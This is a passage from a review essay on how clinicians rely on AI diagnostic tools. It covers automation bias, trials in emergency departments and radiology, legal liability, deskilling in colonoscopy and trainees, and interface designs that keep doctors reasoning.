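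However, a rare disease is not necessarily unfamiliar to an LLM. In the children's study, o1-preview had its largest advantage over clinicians in rare diseases, which medical authors have described at length but an individual doctor may never have seen. The objection is stronger for a new disease, an unusual presentation or a hospital whose patients and records differ from those in the training data. Doctors also do worse on unfamiliar cases, so a doctor needs some reason to think the AI's accuracy has dropped more than their own.

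An AI's answer may also suffer because the doctor asked the wrong questions. The doctor lacks the missing findings too, so this is a reason to doubt both diagnoses and go back to the patient, not to prefer the doctor's. The problem may shrink as AI systems ask more of the questions themselves. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. Real patients may be harder to interview, though, and epocrates notes that information often gets lost between a model and its user. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, disagrees with Emanuel's group about the future role of doctors but expects AI eventually to learn to frame a messy real case accurately.

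Doctors have a better reason to disagree with the system when they have information it didn't receive. Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine to chess, in which computers had surpassed even the best human–computer teams by 2017. But a chess program has the complete position, while a diagnostic program may have no record that a patient looks much worse than she did an hour ago. In Agarwal's experiment, clinical history helped the radiologists, which suggests that such information has some value. An ideal combination of their judgement and the AI's would have raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

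A doctor who thinks the model's answer differs from theirs because it lacks a finding can often test this by entering the finding and asking again. The doctor should enter only the finding, because adding a suspected diagnosis may steer the model. If the answer changes, the missing information probably caused the disagreement. If not, the doctor should ask whether the finding distinguishes between the two diagnoses. The test works less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as an impression of how ill a patient looks.

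Finally, someone has to notice when the system fails. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, argues in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". A doctor can catch an obvious failure, such as a diagnosis based on another patient's blood results, but probably not a bias that is visible only across many patients.

This is a good argument for monitoring the AI but a weaker one for letting each doctor overrule it at will. A hospital could have clinicians diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, then investigate the disagreements. That would reveal a growing problem without giving doctors the chance to overrule every correct answer. It would work only while the hospital still had clinicians able to diagnose well unaided, and heavy use of AI may erode that skill.

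### Dividing the cases

If clinicians working with the AI lose its advantage, a hospital could instead send some cases to the AI and others to a clinician. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each X-ray would be best read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They used the AI's prediction to sort the cases and weighed the cost of errors against $10 for a radiologist's time.

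The AI did best alone when it was confident that an abnormality was absent. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and generally did better without seeing its prediction. If a missed abnormality cost less than about $100, the AI would handle almost every case. If the cost were high enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. Dividing cases between them to minimise errors would also save about $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone.

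Emanuel and colleagues exempt radiology from their argument, on the grounds that AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Agarwal's results suggest that joint judgement can be a poor choice in radiology too. But dividing the cases between radiologists and AI only compensates for how poorly radiologists combined the evidence. If they had combined it correctly, the best policy would have been to give them the AI's prediction in most of the cases where a mistake would be serious.

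The calculation covers one abnormality at a time, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were receiving only the difficult cases. The calculation also requires an AI whose stated probabilities reliably separate easy cases from hard ones. A classifier produces a probability for every image, but an LLM's paragraph may be worded just as confidently when it is wrong as when it is right. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

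The LLM trials give a reason to doubt that hiding the AI's answer from clinicians works outside radiology. The radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's prediction, so hiding it made little difference. But without GPT-5's suggestions, the kidney clinicians would have been about 20 points less accurate. For written cases like theirs, the choice is between the AI alone and a clinician who sees its answer, and in the kidney trial the AI alone did better.

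That result doesn't justify leaving the breathless woman to an LLM, because the findings in the kidney cases had already been collected. She may be better served if software and a doctor share the work on her case than if each patient is assigned to one or the other. Software could take the history and search her records while the doctor examines her and judges how ill she looks. Each would then contribute evidence the other lacks, and the doctor would be less likely to count the same finding twice.

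## What happens in daily practice: time pressure, liability and loss of skill

Doctors in vignette studies diagnose one case at a time without interruption, and most have used the AI for only an hour or two. A hospital doctor may have several patients waiting, a senior colleague to consult, and years of experience with the same software. These conditions could weaken or strengthen the effects seen in experiments.

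### A list of diagnoses in four emergency departments

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports the DDX-BRO trial, which tested Isabel, the program that matches a case description to diseases, on real patients. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with Isabel and periods of usual care. The trial included 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. The breathless woman would not have qualified, because the researchers wanted complaints for which hospitals have no well-defined diagnostic pathway, where they expected software to help most.

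A resident took each patient's history and examined the patient, then typed the findings into Isabel and read its suggestions. Study nurses reminded residents to use Isabel, and residents used it for all but 40 of the 559 patients in the Isabel periods.

The researchers then looked for signs of trouble: unplanned medical care, a changed diagnosis or death within 14 days, or an unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours. In each group, 18% of patients had at least one. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30), so the true figure with Isabel could plausibly be from about 14% to 23%. A large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

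Signs of trouble were also an imprecise measure of diagnostic error. Senior doctors reviewed the records of 100 patients and found a missed opportunity to diagnose correctly in 54% of those with a sign of trouble and 4% of those without. The diagnosis later changed for 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without. This is a more direct measure, but the difference could be due to chance. More patients in the Isabel group needed unplanned care within a week (10% compared with 7%), but this was one of many secondary comparisons.

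In earlier tests, Isabel's list included the right diagnosis about 90% of the time, but such a list might still make little difference in practice. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors would misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients, and that half of those errors come from missing information that Isabel can't supply. The list includes the right disease for 45 of the other 50. If a senior colleague would have caught a third of those 45 errors anyway, 30 remain. If doctors act on the suggestion one time in five, Isabel prevents six errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 9.4%. A study would need tens of thousands of patients to detect a change that small.

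The trial resembled this example in several ways. Residents discussed every patient with a senior emergency doctor and often looked after several patients at once, with frequent interruptions. They consulted Isabel after taking the history and examining the patient, when they already had hypotheses. The English GPs who saw a list late rarely changed their diagnosis. The London GPs who did better with a list saw it before they began asking questions.

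The results offer little evidence that Isabel led residents to consider more diagnoses. They recorded no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of patients with Isabel and 78% without it, and they ordered CT scans for 40% and 38%, respectively. They may have considered more diseases and dismissed them before the patient left, but if so, they did it without ordering noticeably more tests. Hautz and colleagues did not report how often Isabel listed the right diagnosis for these patients, leaving that for a later paper. If it rarely did, the problem would be more with the list than with how residents used it.

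### Radiologists and an alarm for blood clots

Suppose the breathless woman is scanned for a clot in her lung. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a large academic health system where an AI program analyses such scans before a radiologist reads them. If the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the front of the queue and displays an orange alert, with a heatmap over the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. Eight sites adopted the program between 2019 and 2022, and the study tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists.

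Radiologists agreed with the program in 97% of cases when it found no clot and 84% when it found one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. However, a gap would appear even if radiologists ignored the program, because most scans show no clot. The paper cites pooled results for similar programs, which detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot:

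| | Clot present | No clot | Share of AI results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alert | 88 | 126 | 41% |
| No alert | 12 | 774 | 98% |

If the pooled figures applied to this program, a radiologist who read every scan perfectly without looking at the AI's result would agree with 98% of the negative results and 41% of the alerts. The real radiologists agreed with 84% of the alerts, so either the program raises far fewer false alarms than the pooled figures suggest, or radiologists accept many false ones.

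Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations. Radiologists may have learned, from what later happened to patients, that the alerts were usually right. Or they may have grown used to deferring to the program, which would be automation bias.

The right explanation depends on how many alerts were false. If 12% were, radiologists began by rejecting many correct alerts and ended at about the right rate. If 30% were, they may have begun at the right rate and later accepted 18 false alerts in every 100, and patients without clots would have received blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. Learning would raise radiologists' relative AI reliance without lowering their relative self-reliance, while growing deference would lower self-reliance. Neither ratio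 can be calculated, because radiologists did not record an answer before seeing the alert. The researchers took the diagnosis from the radiologists' own reports, so they had no independent check on whether the radiologists or the alerts were right.

Other results from the rollout don't strongly support either explanation. Throughout the period, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the program had cleared. That share should have fallen if they had gradually stopped searching scans with a grey marker, so its stability is mild evidence against a growing number of omission errors. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, but they are too crude a measure to reveal a few unnecessary prescriptions. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the program had not detected. In 54% of these cases, the program and the radiologist agreed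 that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

An independent panel could test whether radiologists had learned or were deferring to the AI by rereading the images behind a random sample of each year's alerts, without seeing the AI's result or the radiologist's. If radiologists had learned, the alerts they stopped rejecting would mostly be correct.

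Individual radiologists also differed widely. Even after five years, some rejected half of the alerts while others accepted nearly all of them. Years of experience were not clearly related to how often radiologists disagreed with the AI, although experience had offered some protection in the mammogram experiment. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected 26% of alerts agreed with the AI most often (91%), while those who inspected 8% and those who inspected 45% both agreed 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI and the 45% group checked it critically. Two radiologists with the same rejection rate may therefore use the program quite differently.

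Rejections fell over time, so neither an experiment that lasts an afternoon nor the first year of this rollout shows how radiologists behave after working with a program for several years. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and the 30% rejection rate in the first year might reflect the same caution.

### Did doctors copy the AI's report?

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in doctors' writing that they deferred to a chatbot. They tested PreA, which interviews patients before they see a specialist, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for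 and against. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report. Patients in the comparison group saw the specialist without using PreA.

Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it. To test whether doctors were adopting the AI's assessments, the researchers tried to classify doctors' notes by whether the patient had used PreA. The classification was hardly better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect (P = 0.81). The history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences when compared separately.

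Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content. The finding is good evidence against wholesale copying, which would probably have left the chatbot's wording in the notes, but weaker evidence that the AI didn't influence diagnoses. A doctor can take "heart failure" from the AI's report and still write it up in their usual words. If PreA usually suggests what the doctor would have diagnosed anyway, the two groups' notes will also look alike, even if doctors defer to it in the few cases where it differs.

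Other results suggest that the specialists used the diagnoses. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The specialists' notes agreed with PreA's diagnosis in 67% of cases and clearly disagreed in under 6%, while most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. Agreement was therefore very high among notes that included a diagnosis, but the researchers did not make the same comparison for doctors who had not seen a report. A stronger test would have PreA interview every patient, hide half of the reports from the doctors, and compare how often each group reached PreA's diagnosis in cases where that diagnosis was wrong.

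Participating doctors saw about 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues who did not take part, so at least some of the time saved went to seeing more patients rather than to thinking longer about each one.

### Ten seconds per image

Time pressure could make doctors rely more on AI because checking its answer takes time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half the images.

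The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. AI help therefore caused more harmful switches than useful ones on this measure, although it brought the estimates closer to the true percentage on average.

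The denominator of the study's 7% rate of automation bias includes all the estimates for which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. In those cases the expert couldn't have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on bad advice, so 7% isn't the chance that an expert will accept bad advice. Some of the 38 switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts working alone missed the true percentage by about 14 points on average, and an expert who judges the same image twice could easily give estimates on different sides of 25%. No group assessed the images twice without the AI, so the study can't show how often this happened.

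The rate of harmful switches was the same with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. In those cases, the experts' errors were larger with the countdown (28 points compared with 19), but the difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much.

There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI. The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then answered 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

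Relying more on AI when rushed can be sensible, because time pressure makes experts less accurate but doesn't affect the software. Under time pressure, experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. The danger is that experts under pressure move towards the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong. Time pressure in a hospital also differs from a countdown on each case because it comes from a long queue, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor with a long queue can choose which cases to spend more time on.

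### Blame for overruling the AI

If the AI flags a clot on the woman's scan but the radiologist sees none, and she later dies of a pulmonary embolism, her family could point out that the AI was right. The Axios report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research on how jurors might respond.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main study in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% found the radiologist liable for missing the bleed when the AI had detected it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025),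 warns that missing something an AI correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

Jurors may be fair in judging a radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI flagged, because the radiologist had correct evidence and dismissed it. Dismissing an alert is less careless when the alerts are often wrong. When the researchers told jurors that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

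However, patients have no reason to sue when a radiologist correctly rejects a false alert, so jurors see only the rejections that went wrong. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept an alert even when it is probably false. The results also suggest that a radiologist who agrees with an AI's mistaken all-clear has some protection. Both effects push radiologists towards agreeing with the AI. Fear of blame could therefore explain part of the fall in rejected clot alerts, in addition to learning and automation bias.

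Doctors could also respond by ordering extra tests, such as scans, to protect themselves. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this "defensive medicine", and Sánchez considers it plausible but notes that nobody has tested it. Sánchez also explains that the law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and that there is no settled custom for using AI. A doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one.

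A later experiment by Bernstein's group suggests that jurors' blame depends partly on how many times the radiologist reads the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after reading the scan once, when the AI had already flagged it. When the radiologist had read the scan twice, 53% did. Radiologists would therefore have a legal reason to read scans twice, but the second reading would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

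Mock jurors who read a short description aren't influenced by lawyers, expert witnesses or fellow jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often doctors would lose in court. Real cases are only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. In November, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would probably protect a doctor who followed bad AI advice more than one who rejected good AI advice.

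### When the AI is switched off

Deskilling is a clinician's loss of unaided ability after working with automated help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others.

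The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

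The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes over the same winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

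Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Nearly three decades of practice seems unlikely to fade in three months. Doctors used to a machine that marks growths may instead have searched less attentively on the days without it. Scientific American reports that the researchers themselves suggest doctors become less motivated and less focused. This would be no better for patients, but the remedy would differ because doctors can regain attention much faster than skill.

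The authors told The Hospitalist that they were surprised by the larger falls at centres with higher starting rates. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to fall in the next. Regression to the mean can't explain the overall fall, but because of it the pattern isn't good evidence that the best doctors lose the most.

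Most of the missed growths may have been less dangerous ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the change as before it (0.063 and 0.062), though these adenomas were too rare in both periods to rule out a meaningful loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a more direct test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

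| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it, but the inexperienced doctors did not keep the improvement they had shown while using it. Their unadjusted rate was higher after AI than before, but the patients in the later phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

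This result makes the Polish finding look less general, but it doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which allows for a fall in detection rate of up to about five percentage points. The software also hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may never have depended on it. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more would also miss a decline in spotting smaller ones.

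If unaided detection does get worse, patients could still benefit overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a centre gains that much whenever the AI is on and loses 6.0 points whenever it is off. If *p* is the share of colonoscopies with AI, the average change is

change in percentage points = 8.1*p* − 6.0(1 − *p*)

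The result is positive when the centre uses AI in more than about 43% of its colonoscopies. The calculation assumes both figures are accurate, but it shows that the harm from deskilling depends on how often doctors have to work without AI.

Some health leaders think medicine can do without certain skills. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade says, better technology lets surgeons deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The comparison is weaker for diagnosis, because doctors who can no longer recognise a clot, for example, without help also can't notice when the software has missed one.

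Finding growths on a screen is also very different from forming and testing hypotheses. Sánchez searched for studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI and found only the Polish one, so the effect of months of LLM use on doctors' diagnostic reasoning remains unmeasured.

### Trainees who start with AI

Experienced doctors learned to diagnose before they had AI, but trainees may never learn to diagnose without it. Educators call this risk "never-skilling", to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of skills a doctor already has. They use "mis-skilling" for learning the AI's mistakes.

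The closest evidence again comes from colonoscopy and is fairly reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. However, the study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. The inexperienced doctors in Norway had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before their study began, so they had not started with AI.

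*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose three written cases with or without GPT-4o. The students' leading diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of cases with the LLM and 32.4% without it. The trial included no later test without the LLM, so it is unknown how much, if anything, the students learned from its explanations.

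One case shows how a student could learn something false from the model. A 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students in the LLM group diagnosed it before consulting the model. The model usually suggested juvenile arthritis, which begins in childhood, and afterwards only 52.9% of the students still had the right answer. Two of those who kept it had asked the model about the age limit for juvenile arthritis, which let them check its suggestion against the patient's age.

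The LLM also seems to have made it harder for students to tell which of their answers were right. Before they used it, more confident students were more often correct. Afterwards, their confidence rose but no longer predicted accuracy. That could hinder learning, because students need to know which diagnoses they got wrong to decide what to study.

Sánchez proposes a trial that would randomly assign residency programmes either to give trainees early access to AI or to withhold it, then score how well the trainees diagnose complex cases without AI. The trial would also need to follow them long enough to show whether any gap in diagnostic skill is temporary or lasting.

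## Designs that keep clinicians reasoning

Software can wait for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing its advice, list possible diagnoses without choosing one, or give feedback only on the doctor's plan. These designs protect against different failures, and most take more of the doctor's time than giving a diagnosis outright.

### Making the doctor answer first

In one simple design, the doctor types in a differential diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. This guards against anchoring on a wrong suggestion and keeps the doctor in practice at forming hypotheses. Its known drawback is that doctors may then ignore good advice, as happened with the radiologists who read X-rays before seeing the AI's flags.

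The form should probably ask for a list of diagnoses, because doctors seem more willing to add to a list than to replace a single answer. The software should also withhold the list from the AI, which might otherwise repeat it. The hospital then has a record of both answers and can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for its own staff. However, busy doctors may type anything to unlock the AI's answer, and the kidney clinicians' first answers may have been weak because they also put in little effort.

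Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they can use advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms in 2021 with members of the public. Participants had to request the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or decide before seeing it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reports that forcing slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve task performance. Participants also liked it least of the designs they tried.

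People with little at stake may resent a delay more than a doctor with a sick patient would, but a doctor with a full waiting room also has reason to resent it. A 30-second wait for each of 30 patients takes 15 minutes out of a shift. Natali (2026), in *Frictional AI*, defends such "desirable inefficiencies" as a way to keep clinicians engaged and maintain their skills. A hospital could limit the lost time by adding the wait only for complaints where a mistake could be fatal.

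A design can add friction through a task clinicians already do, such as writing a referral. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Those who could use an LLM as they liked mostly looked up facts, scanned the answer for one confirming detail and moved on. The researchers then asked five of the 12 to write a note to a specialist and use it as their prompt, and these clinicians engaged more deeply with the reply. Writing a referral makes a doctor organise the case, but the referral usually includes the doctor's suspected diagnosis, which can steer the model. The study did not measure whether the clinicians became more accurate.

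### A list without a favourite

An unranked list of possible diagnoses helps when the doctor would not otherwise have thought of the right disease. The randomised English and Greek trials make it the best-supported design for adding missing hypotheses, provided the doctor sees the list before starting to ask questions. The Swiss trial, in which doctors saw the list later, found no clear benefit.

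An early list of possible diagnoses takes little extra time, so the larger risk is that it reassures doctors about a diagnosis they already favour. Software could ask for the doctor's leading diagnosis and leave it off the list. The 2022 experiments with shortened lists suggest this might help, but nobody has tested whether it would improve accuracy.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

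Miller proposes that software should stop recommending answers and help people test their own. To explain the idea, he describes two friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and offers evidence for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would rather consult, only three chose Bluster. (People do not always like in use what they prefer in principle, as the cognitive forcing results suggest.)

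Miller calls this approach hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI. It targets fixation on one diagnosis, which leads to premature closure. Miller cites a 2003 study by Jenny Rudolph, in which trainee anaesthetists who fixated on an early diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept every option open did little better. The most successful trainees jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore wants software to leave the doctor's intuition alone and make contrary evidence easy to find.

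His sample screen for skin lesions lists seven diagnoses, with the three plausible ones in bold. Clicking on one displays the findings for and against it. A working version, explained in the tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, adds seven sliders so the user can rate how likely each diagnosis is. In another prototype, described in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), evidence the AI extracts from the image stays grey until the user confirms it, then turns blue. The user can also correct the evidence, and the AI updates its hypotheses to match. This lets a doctor fix a feature the AI misread, but a mistaken correction would also pull the AI towards the doctor's error.

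The software needs a way to decide which column a finding belongs in. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which describes a tool for skin images, uses the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*, this is

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) ÷ P(*x* if *h* is false) ]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio from the first section. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero is neutral. With natural logarithms, the swollen calf's ratio of 5 gives a weight of about +1.6 for a clot, and a normal calf's ratio of 0.65 gives about −0.4. The program can add the weights if the findings are independent, and display each in words, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour". A doctor can ignore a weight that makes no medical sense, such as one for the dense hair around a mole.

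"If *h* is false" means that one of the other diseases in the program is the cause. The weights therefore depend on which diseases the program's makers included, and a disease they left out can't appear as an alternative.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the main controlled test, which had 302 participants from the public. They judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A simple model also predicted the price level of each house, and the researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

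| What participants saw | Followed the model when it was wrong | Departed from it when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prediction and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| The evidence for its prediction, but not the prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing participants evidence for all three prices reduced their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points, but increased their disagreement with correct ones by about seven. It did not detectably increase the time they took. Their stated likelihoods were also more accurate. In a follow-up, 95 people explained their choices, and those who saw evidence for every price used it more often than the others did.

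The result depends on the model being wrong so often. If *a* is the share of predictions that are right, and everyone who departs from a wrong prediction finds the right answer, replacing the recommendation with evidence changes accuracy by roughly

change in percentage points = 21(1 − *a*) − 7*a*

The change is a gain of seven points when the model is right half the time, as in the experiment, zero when it is right three-quarters of the time, and a loss of about four points when it is right 90% of the time. People might behave differently with a better model, and laypeople pricing houses are a poor stand-in for doctors. Still, the calculation points to a serious objection to hypothesis-driven support, which is that a hospital that hides the AI's diagnoses gives up more right answers as those diagnoses improve.

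Withholding the AI's recommendation also doesn't stop people from following it when all of its evidence supports the wrong answer. For one house, every item of evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

### One patient on two screens

Suppose the breathless woman has a clot in her lung and two programs read her record, which mentions one-sided chest pain. Both would rank heart failure first.

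| Step | Verdict-style screen | Hypothesis-driven screen |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor opens the case | It displays "Worsening heart failure, 74%", with three supporting findings | It lists a clot, a heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia in no order |
| The doctor considers heart failure | The doctor checks the three findings, and all of them are true | The doctor selects it and sees the same three findings, but also that one-sided pain counts against it |
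| The doctor considers a clot | The screen offers nothing on this | The doctor selects it and sees that the pain fits, and that nobody has recorded an examination of her calves |
| The doctor examines her | The doctor listens to her lungs and looks at her ankles | The doctor also checks her calves, finds one swollen and enters the finding |
| The doctor decides | The doctor prescribes a drug to remove fluid | The estimated probability of a clot rises from 10% to 36%, and the doctor orders a scan |

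This invented case favours the hypothesis-driven screen because of the note about her calves, but a verdict-style program could display missing findings too. In the house-price experiment, the model had a value for every feature, so the experiment did not test prompts about missing information.

A hurried doctor could also select heart failure, read the supporting column and stop. The skin-lesion tutorial tells users they do not need to view every hypothesis. And if the program had favoured a clot, the verdict-style screen would have led the doctor to order the scan sooner.

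### Tests with clinicians

Tests of such interfaces with clinicians are few and small. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues tested a design related to Miller's. It presents two contrasting explanations and leaves the user to judge between them. Experienced users became more confident and, on complex cases, more accurate (a reported increase of 0.24, p = 0.045). Less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because weighing two arguments overloaded them. The evidence for the accuracy gain is weak because it comes from one subgroup and the p-value is close to 0.05.

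In 2025, *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, described a larger comparison that did not yet have results. The competing diagnoses come either from one system that argues for both or from two systems that argue for one each. The study also measures whether clinicians feel that the decision is still theirs. Everyone works through five cases with a single recommendation before the five with competing ones, so practice could improve the later scores. The format also risks leading doctors to assume that one of the two diagnoses must be right.

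*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements drive it. The system still gives a prediction, but the clinician can explore the data behind it. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight kidney clinicians. The five senior clinicians scored 80% with the system and 56% without it, while the three juniors scored 60% with it and 73% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. Screen recordings showed senior clinicians moving between past trends and current results much more than junior clinicians did.

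Both studies weakly suggest that experienced clinicians gain most from having evidence to examine. This is plausible, because a doctor has to know how much weight to give each finding before a list of findings is useful. It would also be a problem, because the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment most needed protection from wrong verdicts.

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months with a Norwegian team building an AI that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers struggled to explain the model's inner workings satisfactorily, but the clinicians came to trust the system because of a simple graph of its predictions that they could compare with their own assessment. Only three clinicians and nine babies took part, and the clinicians saw each prediction after they had decided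 on treatment. The study doesn't show whether they trusted the system when they should have.

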